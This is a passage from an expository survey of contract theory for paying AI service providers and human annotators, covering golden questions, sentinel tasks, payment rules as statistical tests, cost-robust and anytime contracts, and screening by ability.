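which falls towards the bare cost of effort as $n$ grows. The bonus grows too. For ten items it is about 131, and a diligent provider earns it only 16% of the time. With grader B, a batch of five costs 2.11 per item, the same as with a perfect grader, but the bonus is 106 when five good items are worth only 100 to the platform. Only a provider who is truly indifferent to risk would accept such terms.

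The savings also depend on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that a judge model passes everything in 20% of batches, fails everything in 10%, and grades correctly in the other 70%. On a single item, this judge has the same true-pass and false-pass rates as grader A. A batch of five now costs 3.13 per item, and larger batches cost more. At 20 items the cost is 6.70, more than the platform would pay by grading each item separately, because the idle provider still passes in the 20% of batches where the judge passes everything. If the five verdicts were always identical, five grades would provide no more evidence than one, and the cost would be back at 5.93.

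### How many samples to inspect

The batch contract also assumed that the provider either works on an item or doesn't. A provider who can be slightly less careful on every item is harder to hold to a standard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study this problem for annotators, the people who compare pairs of model responses so that a company can train its language model on their preferences.

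An annotator in their model chooses a quality $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the share of comparisons made carefully, and answers the rest by coin toss. The company can't grade the answers directly because careful people disagree about which response is better, but it could ask an expert to judge some of the same pairs and count how often the annotator and the expert agree. If careful annotators and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring the first response, perfect care raises the agreement rate from 50% to just 58%. For three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 samples to reliably separate careful annotators from careless ones.

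Their alternative is to slip in duplicate questions and check whether annotators agree with themselves. If a careful annotator repeats its answer 99% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 99% as care goes from none to complete. The weak point is the assumption that careless annotators choose at random, since an annotator who always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent without reading anything.

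The company then pays according to how many of $n$ inspected samples pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that the annotator is risk-averse, and they ask how quickly the company's payoff approaches the first best as $n$ grows. The answer depends on the Fisher information of a sample, which for a pass-or-fail check is

$$I = \frac{p'(\eta)^2}{p(\eta)\,(1-p(\eta))}$$

where $p(\eta)$ is the pass rate and $p'(\eta)$ is how fast it rises with quality. This is the continuous counterpart of the squared pass-rate gap divided by the variance of a pass, which determined the cost of risk for graders A and B. With the numbers above and a target quality of 0.8, a repeated question carries nearly 100 times as much information as an expert's opinion on a 70–30 pair.

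A threshold contract pays a bonus if enough samples pass, and its shortfall from the first best shrinks like $1/\sqrt{I n \log n}$. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share that pass, and its shortfall shrinks like $1/(In)$. Inspecting four times as many samples therefore cuts the linear contract's shortfall to a quarter but the threshold contract's only to nearly half. No contract can beat the $1/(In)$ rate, though a more complicated one might have a smaller constant.

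The threshold contract does badly because the annotator adjusts to it. With many samples, the bonus gives a strong incentive near the pass mark and almost none elsewhere. An annotator comfortably above the mark will reduce its effort until the risk of failing becomes a concern. More inspection lets it stay closer to the mark, so the chance of failure falls slowly. If quality could take only a few separate values, the annotator couldn't reduce it slightly, and the shortfall under a threshold contract would shrink exponentially, as Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed.

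Liu, Wang and colleagues checked the rates in simulations, using utility functions they chose and agreement rates based on the four datasets. Linear contracts closed the gap faster than threshold contracts. Self-checks generally beat experts, by the widest margin on the dataset where preferences were closest to evenly split. The simulations confirm the mathematics, but no annotator was paid under these contracts, so we don't know how people would respond. The theory also assumes independent samples, which the moody judge violates. The gap comes entirely from risk, so it disappears if the annotator is risk-neutral and can be fined.

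Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend the threshold result to a wide class of quality estimates. Golden questions are questions with known answers that a company hides among the ordinary ones. The theory requires them to have clear answers and to look like the rest, because an annotator who can spot them will take care only over those. They also ran an experiment in which 90 people recruited on Prolific each answered nine questions, two of them golden, and earned a bonus worth half their base pay if they got both right. Half of the participants saw golden questions that looked ordinary, and the other half saw golden questions that contained an instruction to choose a particular response.

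Among people who saw the ordinary-looking questions, those who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven questions, and those who didn't scored 81.1%. With the instructed questions, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%. So the ordinary-looking questions separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better, although with 45 people in each group the difference could well be chance. The experiment can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everybody was offered it.

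### When the draft is already nearly right

A perfect grader doesn't help much if careless work is nearly always good, as is increasingly common where people check an AI system's draft. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model a worker who receives a draft that is wrong with probability $p$. With effort $e$ the worker catches an error with probability $q(e)$, and with no effort it submits the draft unchanged. They prove that if pay is linear in the number of correct answers and the worker is risk-neutral, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to $1/p$ to keep effort above any fixed level. They credit Bastani and Cachon with first describing the problem.

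The running example fits this model. Suppose the draft is wrong half the time and effort catches 80% of the errors. The probability of good work is then 0.5 without effort and 0.9 with it, as before, and expected pay under a perfect grader is 4.50. If the draft is wrong only 5% of the time, effort raises the probability of good work from 0.95 to 0.99. Because this gap is only 0.04, the bonus rises to 50 and expected pay to 49.50, nearly all of which is rent.

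Effort is also worth less when the draft is good, so the platform may not want it. If good work is worth 20, raising its chance by 0.04 is worth 0.80, which is less than the effort costs. The paradox matters when rare errors are expensive, as in a medical review. With the better draft, checking is worth its cost whenever good work is worth more than 50, but a platform that pays for each correct item wouldn't pay enough to induce checking until good work was worth about 1,240. With the worse draft, the two thresholds are 5 and 11.25.

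Yin and colleagues prove that if the worker is risk-neutral, expected pay must still grow at least as fast as $\log(1/p)$ under any rule that is based on accuracy alone and never lowers pay when one more answer is correct. This is safest read as a result about batches of a fixed size, because a larger batch can offset a better draft. With a draft that is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect grader and a batch of 50, paying only if all 50 are right costs 2.29 per item, with a bonus of 189. With grader A instead, a diligent worker's entire batch would pass only about once in 290 attempts, so the bonus would have to be about 36,000.

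Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to plant errors. On a random fraction $\rho$ of tasks, the platform deliberately shows the worker a wrong draft whose correct answer it already knows, and it pays a bonus $b$ if the worker fixes it. They call these sentinel tasks. A worker with utility $\mu$ from money chooses effort so that

$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e)$$

and the draft's ordinary error rate $p$ drops out. In the running example, if a tenth of tasks are sentinels, effort raises expected pay by $0.1 \times 0.8 \times b$, so a bonus of 25 covers its cost of 2. Expected pay is also exactly 2. An idle worker never earns the bonus, so it has no rent, however good the draft usually is.

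The platform needs a supply of tasks with known answers, and it pays for work on them but learns nothing new from it. Workers also mustn't be able to recognise the planted errors without doing the checking. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI system made and people later corrected, since these look natural.

Compared with paying for accuracy, the scheme cut the budget needed to estimate a statistical quantity to a given precision by about 80% in tests on survey data and 70% in tests on protein data. The workers in these tests were simulated and followed the model's assumptions about effort exactly, so these savings are what the theory predicts, and the savings with real workers might be smaller.

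### When a blunter grade works better

None of these results gives the platform a reason to prefer a less accurate grader when a more accurate one costs no more. Two other lines of research do, because grades serve a different purpose in them.

*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) considers a principal who can't pay the agent. A school, for example, can only decide what employers learn about its students, and employers pay each student according to expected quality. Suppose that reaching quality $x$ costs a student $x^2/2$ and that employers pay $x$. If the school reveals quality exactly, the student chooses $x = 1$ and nets 0.5. If it reveals only whether quality is at least 1.9, the student can earn 1.9 at a cost of about 1.8 or fail and earn nothing, so the student chooses $x = 1.9$, nearly twice the quality.

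When students differ in ability, a high pass mark also makes some give up. Xiao finds that a pass-or-fail test produces the highest average quality when abilities are concentrated towards the top of the range. When they are concentrated towards the bottom, the school should set a minimum that everyone can meet and reveal exact quality above it.

Xiao's result doesn't contradict Grossman and Hart. A platform that sets its own payments loses nothing from a more precise grader, because it can still pay the same amount for every grade above a pass mark. Xiao's result applies when somebody else provides the reward, for example when a freelancer cares mainly about the rating that future clients will see.

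The second reason is that workers learn about their own ability from their grades. In *Vague by Design* (Ostrizek 2022), a firm employs a risk-averse worker for two periods, and neither of them knows the worker's ability or sees the quality of the output. The firm chooses how precisely to evaluate the work, and the worker learns about its ability from its pay. Effort is more productive when the worker is able, so a worker who comes to believe it lacks ability needs a bigger bonus to keep trying.

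To see why this raises costs on average, suppose that effort lifts the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 for a weak worker and from 0.5 to 1 for a strong one, and that the two types are equally common. A worker who doesn't know its type expects a gain of 0.4 and needs a bonus of 5. Once workers know their types, a weak one needs 6.67 and a strong one needs 4, for an average of 5.33. The average rises because the weak worker's bonus goes up by 1.67, while the strong worker's falls by only 1.

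The firm therefore faces a trade-off in the first period, because a precise evaluation makes effort cheaper to buy now but more expensive later. Ostrizek shows that the best compromise is a tough evaluation, in which bad work never earns the bonus and good work sometimes misses it. Grader B is tough in this sense. A worker who fails can attribute the failure to a harsh grader, and so doesn't lose too much confidence. If the worker starts out overconfident, toughness also protects a belief that makes them cheap to motivate.

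The argument fails if workers can judge their own output. A programmer who can see that her patch works learns about her ability whatever grade she gets, so a vague grade only makes her pay riskier. The argument also doesn't apply in the last period, when there is no later bonus to keep down, so the firm in Ostrizek's model evaluates as precisely as it can.

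## Payment rules as statistical tests

With a pass-or-fail grade, the platform only has to choose the size of the bonus. Many graders give more detailed scores. A language model used as a judge might score a post from one to ten, and then the platform has to decide how much, if anything, to pay for each score. Saig and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on buying machine-written text, showed that statisticians had already largely solved this problem. In the paper, the platform wants the provider to run an expensive language model but sees only a score, so it has to judge how strongly the score indicates that the provider used it.

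A hypothesis test is a rule that specifies, for each possible score, whether to conclude that the provider used the expensive model. The test gives a false positive when it accepts a cheap model's work as the expensive model's, and a false negative when it rejects the expensive model's work. (The false-pass rate $f$ is instead the chance that bad work passes.) In *Incentivizing Quality AI with Statistical and Adaptive Contracts*, a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Talgam-Cohen describes the best contracts as "essentially scaled optimal hypothesis tests".

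### Turning payments into a test

Suppose a payment rule $t(g)$ is never negative and its largest payment is $B > 0$. Dividing every payment by $B$ gives a statistical test that accepts with probability $\psi(g) = t(g)/B$ when the grade is $g$. Multiplying any test by a positive amount of money gives a payment rule.

Let $TP$ be the chance that the test accepts the expensive model's work, $FP$ the chance that it accepts the cheap model's work, and $c$ the extra cost of the expensive model. The provider earns $B \cdot TP$ on average with the expensive model and $B \cdot FP$ with the cheap one, so it uses the expensive one if

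$$B\,(TP - FP) \ge c$$

The difference $TP - FP$ is the pass-rate gap again, except that the platform now chooses which grades count as a pass. Since the false-negative rate is $FN = 1 - TP$, the smallest maximum payment for a given test is

$$B = \frac{c}{TP - FP} = \frac{c}{1 - (FP + FN)}$$

and the provider's average pay is

$$B \cdot TP = \frac{c}{1 - FP/TP}$$

A platform that wants to minimize its largest possible payment should use the test with the smallest sum of false positive and false negative rates. If it wants to minimize average pay, it should use the test with the smallest ratio of false positive rate to true positive rate.

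By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the first of these tests, which minimizes the sum of the errors, accepts every grade that is more likely with the expensive model than with the cheap one. The gap $TP - FP$ then equals the total variation distance between the two models' grade distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. So the smallest maximum payment is the extra cost divided by this distance. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves this for a provider with two options. If the two models never receive the same grade, the distance is 1 and the platform can get the expensive model by promising no more than its extra cost. If every grade is as likely with one model as with the other, the distance is 0 and no payment is large enough.

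### The running example with four grades

Suppose grader A scores work from 1 to 4, and the platform has been counting a 3 or a 4 as a pass. The scores below are invented to match grader A's true-pass rate of 0.9 and false-pass rate of 0.2.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if the work is good | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance if the work is bad | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
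| Chance with effort | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Chance without effort | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| With effort ÷ without | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.8 |

Scores of 3 and 4 are more likely with effort than without it, so the test with the smallest sum of errors accepts both. The total variation distance is $0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28$, and the bonus is $2/0.28 = 7.14$, the same as when grader A only passed or failed the work.

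The ratio of false to true positives is smallest when the platform pays only for a score of 4, because that score is the strongest evidence of effort.

| | Pay for a 3 or a 4 | Pay for a 4 only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the bonus with effort | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Chance of the bonus without effort | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Sum of error rates | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| False positives ÷ true positives | 0.66 | 0.56 |
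| Smallest bonus | 7.14 | 10 |
| Average pay | 5.93 | 4.50 |

Paying only for a score of 4 saves the platform 1.43 on average. This lowers the average payment to what it would be with a perfect grader, because bad work never receives a 4, just as it never passes grader B. But the bonus is 40% larger, and a diligent provider earns nothing in over half of cases.

Saig and colleagues prove that when there are only two grades, paying for a pass and nothing for a fail minimizes the maximum payment, the average payment and the variance of payments, as long as the expensive model has the highest pass rate. The platform therefore doesn't have to choose among these goals.

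The connection to testing doesn't depend on risk neutrality. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026) consider a risk-averse agent who controls a physical system, such as a generator that helps keep a power grid's frequency steady. The principal sees only noisy readings and may use just two levels of payment, the lower of which can be a fine. The best contract pays the higher amount when the readings are sufficiently more likely under high effort than under low effort, which is a likelihood-ratio test. Without the restriction to two levels, Holmstrom's condition would make a risk-averse agent's pay vary with every change in the likelihood ratio. Jeong and colleagues impose the restriction so that the agent can easily understand the contract.

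### Several cheaper models

A real provider usually has more than one way to cut costs. Suppose it can run a small model that costs nothing and does good work 50% of the time, a medium model that costs 1 and does good work 70% of the time, or a large model that costs 2 and does good work 90% of the time. The pass-or-fail form of Grader A passes their work 55%, 69% and 83% of the time, respectively.

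The platform wants the large model, so its bonus has to be large enough to deter a switch to either smaller model. Switching to the small model saves 2 and lowers the pass rate by 0.28, while switching to the medium one saves 1 and lowers it by 0.14. Deterring either switch takes a bonus of 7.14. If the medium model cost only 0.5, switching to it would save 1.5, and the platform would have to pay a bonus of 10.71.

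A provider will not use some models under any contract. Choosing between the small and large models by coin toss gives the same pass rate as the medium model and costs 1 on average. If the medium model cost 1.2, the provider would prefer the small or the large model whatever the bonus. Saig and colleagues show that, in general, some contract gets the provider to use a given model unless a mixture of the others produces the same distribution of grades at a lower average cost. Some contract can therefore always get the provider to use a model with the highest average score.

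With several alternatives, the test has to separate one model from a whole group, and if the cost savings differ, the best contract may need more than two levels of payment. Finding the best contract of any form is still a routine linear program. *Delegated Classification* showed that finding the best contract that pays either $B$ or nothing is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

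### When the platform doesn't know the costs

The platform usually can't see what a model costs the provider to run. Saig and colleagues therefore introduced cost-robust contracts, which work whenever the most expensive model costs at most $b$ more than the cheapest. The platform has to know $b$ but nothing else about costs.

Their main theorem extends the link between contracts and tests to this case. Let $FP_i$ be the chance that the test accepts work from alternative $i$, and let $R$ be the false-negative rate plus the largest of these false-positive rates. The smallest maximum payment that works for all permitted costs is $b/(1 - R)$, using the test that minimises $R$, which statisticians call a minimax test. To minimise average pay, the platform instead chooses the test that minimises $\rho$, the largest ratio of false-positive to true-positive rates, and pays $b/(1-\rho)$ on average.

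The proof works by finding the worst case. The bonus is enough to rule out alternative $i$ if

$$B\,(TP - FP_i) \ge c_n - c_i$$

where $c_n$ is the cost of the model that the platform wants. The right-hand side is never larger than $b$, so a contract that works when every alternative saves exactly $b$ also works when some save less. In the worst case, then, all of the alternatives are free and the wanted model costs $b$. The platform can't rule this case out, so no contract that is supposed to work for all permitted costs can be cheaper than the best contract for this one. Here the savings are all the same, so the only alternative that matters is the one that the test finds hardest to tell apart from the wanted model. Replacing $FP_i$ with the largest false-positive rate gives $B = b/(1-R)$.

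In the example with three models, $b$ is 2. The platform doesn't know that the medium model costs 1, so it has to allow for that model being free. The large model fails 17% of the time and the medium one passes 69% of the time, so $R = 0.17 + 0.69 = 0.86$ and the bonus is $2/0.14 = 14.29$, twice what the platform would pay if it knew the costs. Average pay would be 11.86, but the large model adds only 8 in value over the small one, so the platform would rather not buy it. Rewarding only a score of 4 lowers average pay to 9, which is still more than 8.

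Saig and colleagues also prove a limit on how much more the platform may have to pay because it doesn't know the provider's costs. If every alternative saves the provider between $a$ and $b$, the robust contract's maximum payment is at most $b/a$ times the smallest one possible with known costs. The three-model example reaches this limit, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. The guarantee is therefore strong when the alternatives all cost about the same, but very weak if one of them costs almost as much as the model that the platform wants.

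### When a single pass mark is enough

Threshold contracts, which pay the full bonus at or above a pass mark and nothing below it, are easy to explain. Saig and colleagues compare them to services that let a dissatisfied user regenerate a response for free, so the user pays only for a response that is good enough.

Under the monotone likelihood ratio condition, the cost-robust contract with the smallest maximum payment is a threshold contract. Its pass mark is the lowest grade that is more likely with the most expensive model than with the second most expensive. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test separates those two models better. The condition also implies that cheaper models reach any given pass mark less often, so the second most expensive model is the hardest to tell apart from the most expensive. If the platform instead wants to minimize average pay, the condition leads to a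 simpler contract that pays only for the top grade.

When the platform knows the costs, the monotone likelihood ratio condition doesn't guarantee that a threshold contract is best. The smallest model may be the bigger temptation even if its grades are easier to recognise, because it saves much more money. *Delegated Classification* gives an example in which the condition holds but the best contract isn't a threshold. A threshold is optimal if the condition holds and the chance of reaching the pass mark rises with cost at a decreasing rate. Rogerson assumed similar diminishing returns for a different purpose.

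The provider in that paper trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and the client can't see how many training examples the provider pays for. The client pays according to the classifier's accuracy on a fresh set of items. In simulations based on a database of learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of examples, a threshold contract had the smallest maximum payment in more than 85% of cases. Requiring a simple contract generally raised the maximum payment by less than 1%. The extra condition is sufficient, but thresholds often did well without it.

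The simulations also show that average accuracy doesn't determine the required budget. Two training methods both needed about 23,000 examples to reach 94% accuracy, but one required a much larger budget. The budget depends on how easily the platform can distinguish training on 23,000 examples from training on somewhat fewer. This is easier when the accuracy scores differ more.

### Experiments with language models in 2024

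Saig and colleagues tested their contracts on benchmark scores for Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama, which were already a few generations old by 2026. Each model came in three sizes, with about 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the contract was meant to get the provider to use the largest. They estimated running costs from electricity use, at roughly $0.18, $0.24 and $0.64 per million tokens. No provider took part, so they calculated the payments that a profit-maximising provider would require.

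The first experiment used pass-or-fail tests for code from two sets of programming problems. MBPP has 974 beginners' problems with three tests each, and HumanEval has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests. Not knowing the provider's costs raised the required payment by 14.9% on MBPP and 14.7% on HumanEval. The two figures are close because both come from the prices of the same three models, and they would change with different prices. Using the medium model saves the provider about 0.40 dollars, but a platform that doesn't know this has to assume that the medium model could save as much as the small one does, about 0.46 dollars, or 1.15 times the actual saving.

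Although MBPP is the easier benchmark, its contracts were more expensive. The large model's pass rate was closer to the smaller models', so the tests gave weaker evidence of which model the provider had used.

The second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that the language model GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. Saig and colleagues first required that a higher score never earn less. The contract with the lowest average pay cost 4.19 dollars per million tokens if the platform knew the costs and 4.82 if it didn't, a rise of 15%. The contract with the smallest maximum payment paid at most 6.16 with known costs and 6.63 with unknown costs. The paper reports this as a 1.7% increase, which must be a mistake, because 6.63 is about 7.6% more than 6.16. After the correction, not knowing the costs still raises payments only modestly, but the smallest increase is no longer close to zero.

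The reported payments also show that some of these contracts are fragile. The robust contract with the lowest average pay has a maximum payment of 12.2, so the large model must earn it about 39% of the time. A possible saving of 0.46 then implies that the large model's pass rate is only about 4 percentage points above its nearest rival's. On 80 conversations, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. If the true gap were 2 points, the bonus would have to be twice as large.

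Dropping the requirement that higher scores never earn less made the problem worse. Average pay under the robust contract fell from 4.82 to 0.92, but the maximum payment rose to 73.4. The contract therefore pays out for about one response in 80, and it relies on a gap of 0.6 percentage points, or roughly one response in the benchmark. A provider's pay would depend on a rare outcome whose odds the platform had guessed from a single result. The smallest possible maximum payment also fell, from 6.63 to 3.91. This couldn't have happened if the monotone likelihood ratio condition held, so GPT-4's scores didn't satisfy it, at least in this small sample.

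### When the platform can leave at any time

All of these contracts assume that both sides know how much work the provider will do before it gets paid, but customers of AI services can usually leave whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, published in October 2026, considers a provider who sends every task either to an expensive model or to a cheap one, and a platform that may leave after any task. The platform pays when it leaves, and the provider doesn't know when that will be, so the paper looks for contracts that make the expensive model the better choice for the provider whatever the platform's exit rule is.

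A flat fee for each period fails here too. Paying for each pass is the right rule for a single task, but if the platform needs only one working patch and leaves as soon as one passes, it pays exactly one bonus whichever model the provider uses. If the expensive model costs $c_H$ per attempt and passes with probability $p$, the provider expects to spend $c_H/p$ to get the first pass. With a cheap model that costs $c_L$ per attempt and passes with probability $q$, it expects to spend $c_L/q$. The provider therefore picks the model with the lower expected cost, and raising the bonus doesn't change that choice.

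The paper illustrates this with two Claude models on a benchmark of software bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $27.03 per task and solved 61% of them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $8.05 and solved half, so one pass costs about $44 with Opus and $16 with Sonnet. This isn't necessarily a bad outcome unless the platform needs something that Sonnet can't do. If Sonnet leaves after its first pass and the test is reliable, the platform gets the same working patch after a few more attempts. The failure matters more when a pass is weak evidence of quality, because the cheap model then has more chances to get bad work past the grader.

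The contract that pays only if every task passes has the opposite weakness, because a platform that leaves after the first failure never pays anything.

Limiting the number of tasks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the expensive model costs 2 per task and passes 75% of the time, the cheap one is free and passes 25% of the time, and the platform stays for at most two tasks. The platform pays 4 if it leaves after one task that passed, and 8 if it leaves after two tasks that both passed. If the provider knows how long the platform will stay, either bonus is just large enough to make the expensive model as profitable as the cheap one. Now suppose the platform leaves after the first task if it passes, and otherwise stays for a second. With the expensive model, the provider has a 75% chance of making a profit of 2 and a 25% chance of losing 4, so it makes 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for the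 cheap model.

### A rule that survives any exit

The contract that works is a running version of the same statistical test. Let $M$ be the probability of all the grades so far under the cheap model, divided by their probability under the expensive one. When the platform leaves, it pays a fixed amount $B$ if $M$ is at most 1 and nothing otherwise. $M$ is at most 1 when the grades are at least as likely under the expensive model as under the cheap one.

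With grader A and the running example, a pass multiplies $M$ by $0.55/0.83$, or 0.66, and a fail multiplies it by $0.45/0.17$, or 2.65. A fail therefore outweighs two passes but not three. In practice, the provider gets paid if at least about 70% of its work has passed when the platform leaves. This threshold lies between the pass rates of an idle provider (55%) and a diligent one (83%).

The proof uses $M$ as a set of weights. The cheap model's average pay equals the expensive model's average pay after multiplying the payment in each possible history by its value of $M$. If $w$ is the payment at exit, the incentive constraint becomes

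$$E_H[\,w\,(1 - M)\,] \ge \text{extra cost of the expensive model until exit}$$

where $E_H$ is the average when the provider uses the expensive model. For a given maximum payment, the left-hand side is largest if the platform pays the maximum whenever $M$ is below 1 and nothing whenever it is above 1. This is true however the platform decides to leave, so a single rule is best against every possible exit. Only the size of the payment depends on which exits are possible:

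$$B^* = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{C_H(\tau) - C_L(\tau)}{TV(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is an exit rule, $C_H$ and $C_L$ are the expected costs of the two models until exit, and $TV$ is the total variation distance between the sequences of grades that the two models produce by then. For a single task, this reduces to the earlier formula, $2/0.28 = 7.14$.

Suppose the platform stays for at most four tasks in the running example. The required payment is 16.93 if it always stays for all four, and 18 if it might leave early. The exit rule that weakens incentives most is to leave after three tasks if exactly two have passed, and otherwise to stay for the fourth. With two passes, the provider needs just one more to be paid. A careless provider is more often in this position than a diligent one, but leaving still weakens the incentive to be diligent, because a diligent provider would have had a better chance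 of passing the fourth task. The paper finds the same pattern in a longer example, in which the most damaging exits come when $M$ is close to 1.

The paper gives an efficient method for calculating the payment. The method works backwards from the last task and checks at each point whether leaving or staying would do more harm. For pass-or-fail grades, the amount of computation grows only with the square of the maximum number of tasks.

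This contract minimises the maximum payment, but its average payment may be higher than the platform would like. The payment is 18 whenever the provider is above the mark, so a platform that left after one successful task would pay 18 for a single item. The paper finds that the contract with the lowest average payment is more complicated, with payments that differ from one history to another.

A diligent provider might not like it either, because the platform can leave the moment the running total falls below the mark and keep the work without paying. In the four-task example, a platform that did this would leave a diligent provider unpaid 43% of the time. To protect the provider, the contract can be more lenient and pay as long as $M$ is at most $1/\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ below 1. Ville's inequality then ensures that a diligent provider goes unpaid with probability at most $\alpha$, no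 matter when the platform leaves.

But grading tasks one at a time leaves little leeway. If a single failure doesn't push $M$ over the threshold, a platform that leaves after one task always pays, and the provider has no reason to make an effort. Avoiding this requires $\alpha$ to be above $0.17/0.45$, or 0.38, in the running example. For Opus and Sonnet, $\alpha$ must be above 0.78, which is a very weak guarantee. Grading larger batches would help, because a month's work can give much stronger evidence than one task, and the theory allows each step to be as large as the parties like.

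### Using only a promised service level

To calculate $M$, the platform must know how often each model earns each grade. *Anytime Contracts* also gives a version in which the platform needs only a promise, such as "the average score will be at least $s_0$". The platform keeps a running total $E$ that starts at 1. Before each task it chooses a stake $\lambda$, and after seeing the score $s$ it multiplies $E$ by $1 + \lambda(s_0 - s)$. Scores below $s_0$ raise $E$ and scores above it lower $E$, as if the platform were betting that the provider would fall short. When the platform leaves, it pays if $E$ is at most $1/\alpha$. A provider whose expected score is always at least $s_0$ goes unpaid with probability at most $\alpha$.

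With a suitable stake, this becomes the likelihood-ratio rule. In the running example, count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and set $s_0 = 0.83$. A stake of 1.98 then multiplies $E$ by 0.66 after a pass and by 2.65 after a fail, as before. A platform that guessed a stake of 1 would have a pass mark of 76% instead of 70%.

The platform can use the promise instead of the grade distributions to decide whether to pay, but it still needs both models' distributions and costs to work out how large the payment must be. A platform with no idea what the cheap model can do could run this check fairly, but couldn't be sure the payment was large enough to make the provider use the expensive model.

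### Tests on leaderboard data

The paper applied these contracts to 2026 data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records how often AI agents complete tasks and what they cost to run. The tasks were 50 real software bugs, and the paper used each model's success rate as its chance of passing.

With Opus 4.1 as the promised model and Sonnet 3.7 as the cheap substitute, the paper compared the required payment with what would be enough if the exit date were known. The markup was larger for contracts that could last longer, because they give the platform more ways to leave, and for contracts that gave the provider more leeway. In a contract of up to 25 tasks, the version based on a promised service level was nearly as cheap as the likelihood-ratio rule when the stake was close to ideal.

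The last experiment tested whether a contract designed to rule out one substitute also rules out others. The promised model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 72% of the tasks at 9.28 dollars each, and the contract was designed against Sonnet 3.7, which solved 54% at 7.78 dollars. This contract also made Sonnet 4.5 more profitable for the provider than every other Claude model on the leaderboard. The theory doesn't guarantee this. The paper gives an artificial example with three tasks in which a contract rules out one model but not another that is both less accurate and more expensive. That can't happen with a fixed duration, where a less accurate model always does worse under the test.

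As in 2024, these calculations are about what a profit-maximising provider would do. They also treat the leaderboard's success rates as exact. With 50 tasks, the difference between 61% and 50% is five or six bugs, and a second set of 50 could easily produce a different gap and a very different payment.

### What the platform still has to know

The grade distributions are the weakest point of all these contracts, and overestimating grades does much more damage than underestimating them. In *Delegated Classification*, the client estimated the learning curve from a small pilot dataset. Underestimating the classifier's accuracy did little harm. But if the client overestimated it even slightly, the provider's best response was to train on the smallest dataset available, because the target was too hard to be worth attempting. A platform that bases its pass mark on a benchmark should therefore set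 it a little lower than the benchmark suggests, particularly if its own tasks are harder than the benchmark's.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) considers a principal who knows only the average score that each level of effort produces, and looks for the contract that does best in the worst case. It builds on Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result that when a principal doesn't know all of the agent's options, the best guarantee comes from a linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of the outcome. A likelihood-ratio test designed to distinguish three known models may be useless if the provider runs a fourth. A linear contract uses the evidence less efficiently, but it doesn't require a complete list of the models that the provider might run.

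The list may also leave out the provider's choice of how many tokens to use. Sreenivas and Larson model this choice alongside the choice of language model, assuming that checking the result is free.

The results on maximum payments also don't require the provider to cover its costs. This doesn't matter in the running example, where idling is free. If even the cheapest model costs money, the platform has to check separately that the provider is willing to participate, especially if the provider might leave just after an unlucky failure.

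Finally, none of these contracts allows any part of the provider's type to be hidden except cost. Suppose a less able provider can raise the chance of good work only from 0.5 to 0.8, at the same cost of 2. Grader A's pass-rate gap falls to 0.21, and the smallest bonus that works rises from 7.14 to 9.52. Offering everyone 7.14 gets no effort from this provider, and offering everyone 9.52 overpays the abler one. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) describes a statistical version of this problem, in which applicants who know how promising their proposals are choose from a menu of tests.

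## Hidden ability and menus paid on a noisy score

With grader A, the more able provider works for a bonus of 7.14, while the less able one needs 9.52. The platform can't learn a provider's ability by asking, because both would claim to need 9.52. It can instead offer a menu of contracts designed so that providers of different ability choose different ones, which economists call screening.

### Why able providers pose as less able ones

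The standard model comes from regulation. In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, Laffont and Tirole (1986) studied a regulator who sees a firm's costs but can't tell whether low costs reflect easy circumstances or hard work. They proposed letting the firm choose from a menu of contracts.

Their model applies to a platform if we replace cost with quality. Let quality be $q = \theta + e$, where $\theta$ is the provider's ability and $e$ its effort. Ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Effort costs the provider $e^2/2$, so each extra unit costs more than the one before, and each unit of quality is worth 1 to the platform. The provider has no other offer, and for now we assume the grader measures quality exactly.

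If the platform could see ability, it would want every provider to raise effort until its marginal cost equaled its marginal value, which happens at $e = 1$. It would pay 0.5 to cover the cost of that effort and keep $\theta + 0.5$, or 1 on average.

When ability is hidden, an able provider can profit by understating it. A provider with ability 1 is supposed to deliver quality 2 for a payment of 0.5. If it claims an ability of 0.5, it has to deliver only 1.5 for the same payment. That takes an effort of 0.5, which costs 0.125, so the provider makes 0.375. A provider with low ability can't gain by overstating it, because meeting the abler provider's target would cost it far more than 0.5.

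Screening works because extra quality costs abler providers less. At quality $q$, the marginal cost to a provider of ability $\theta$ is $q - \theta$. On a graph of pay against quality, the curve joining the combinations a provider finds equally attractive is therefore flatter for an abler provider, so the curves of two types can cross only once. Under this single-crossing condition, if a provider would accept a higher quality requirement for more pay, every abler provider would too, so contracts that require higher quality attract abler providers.

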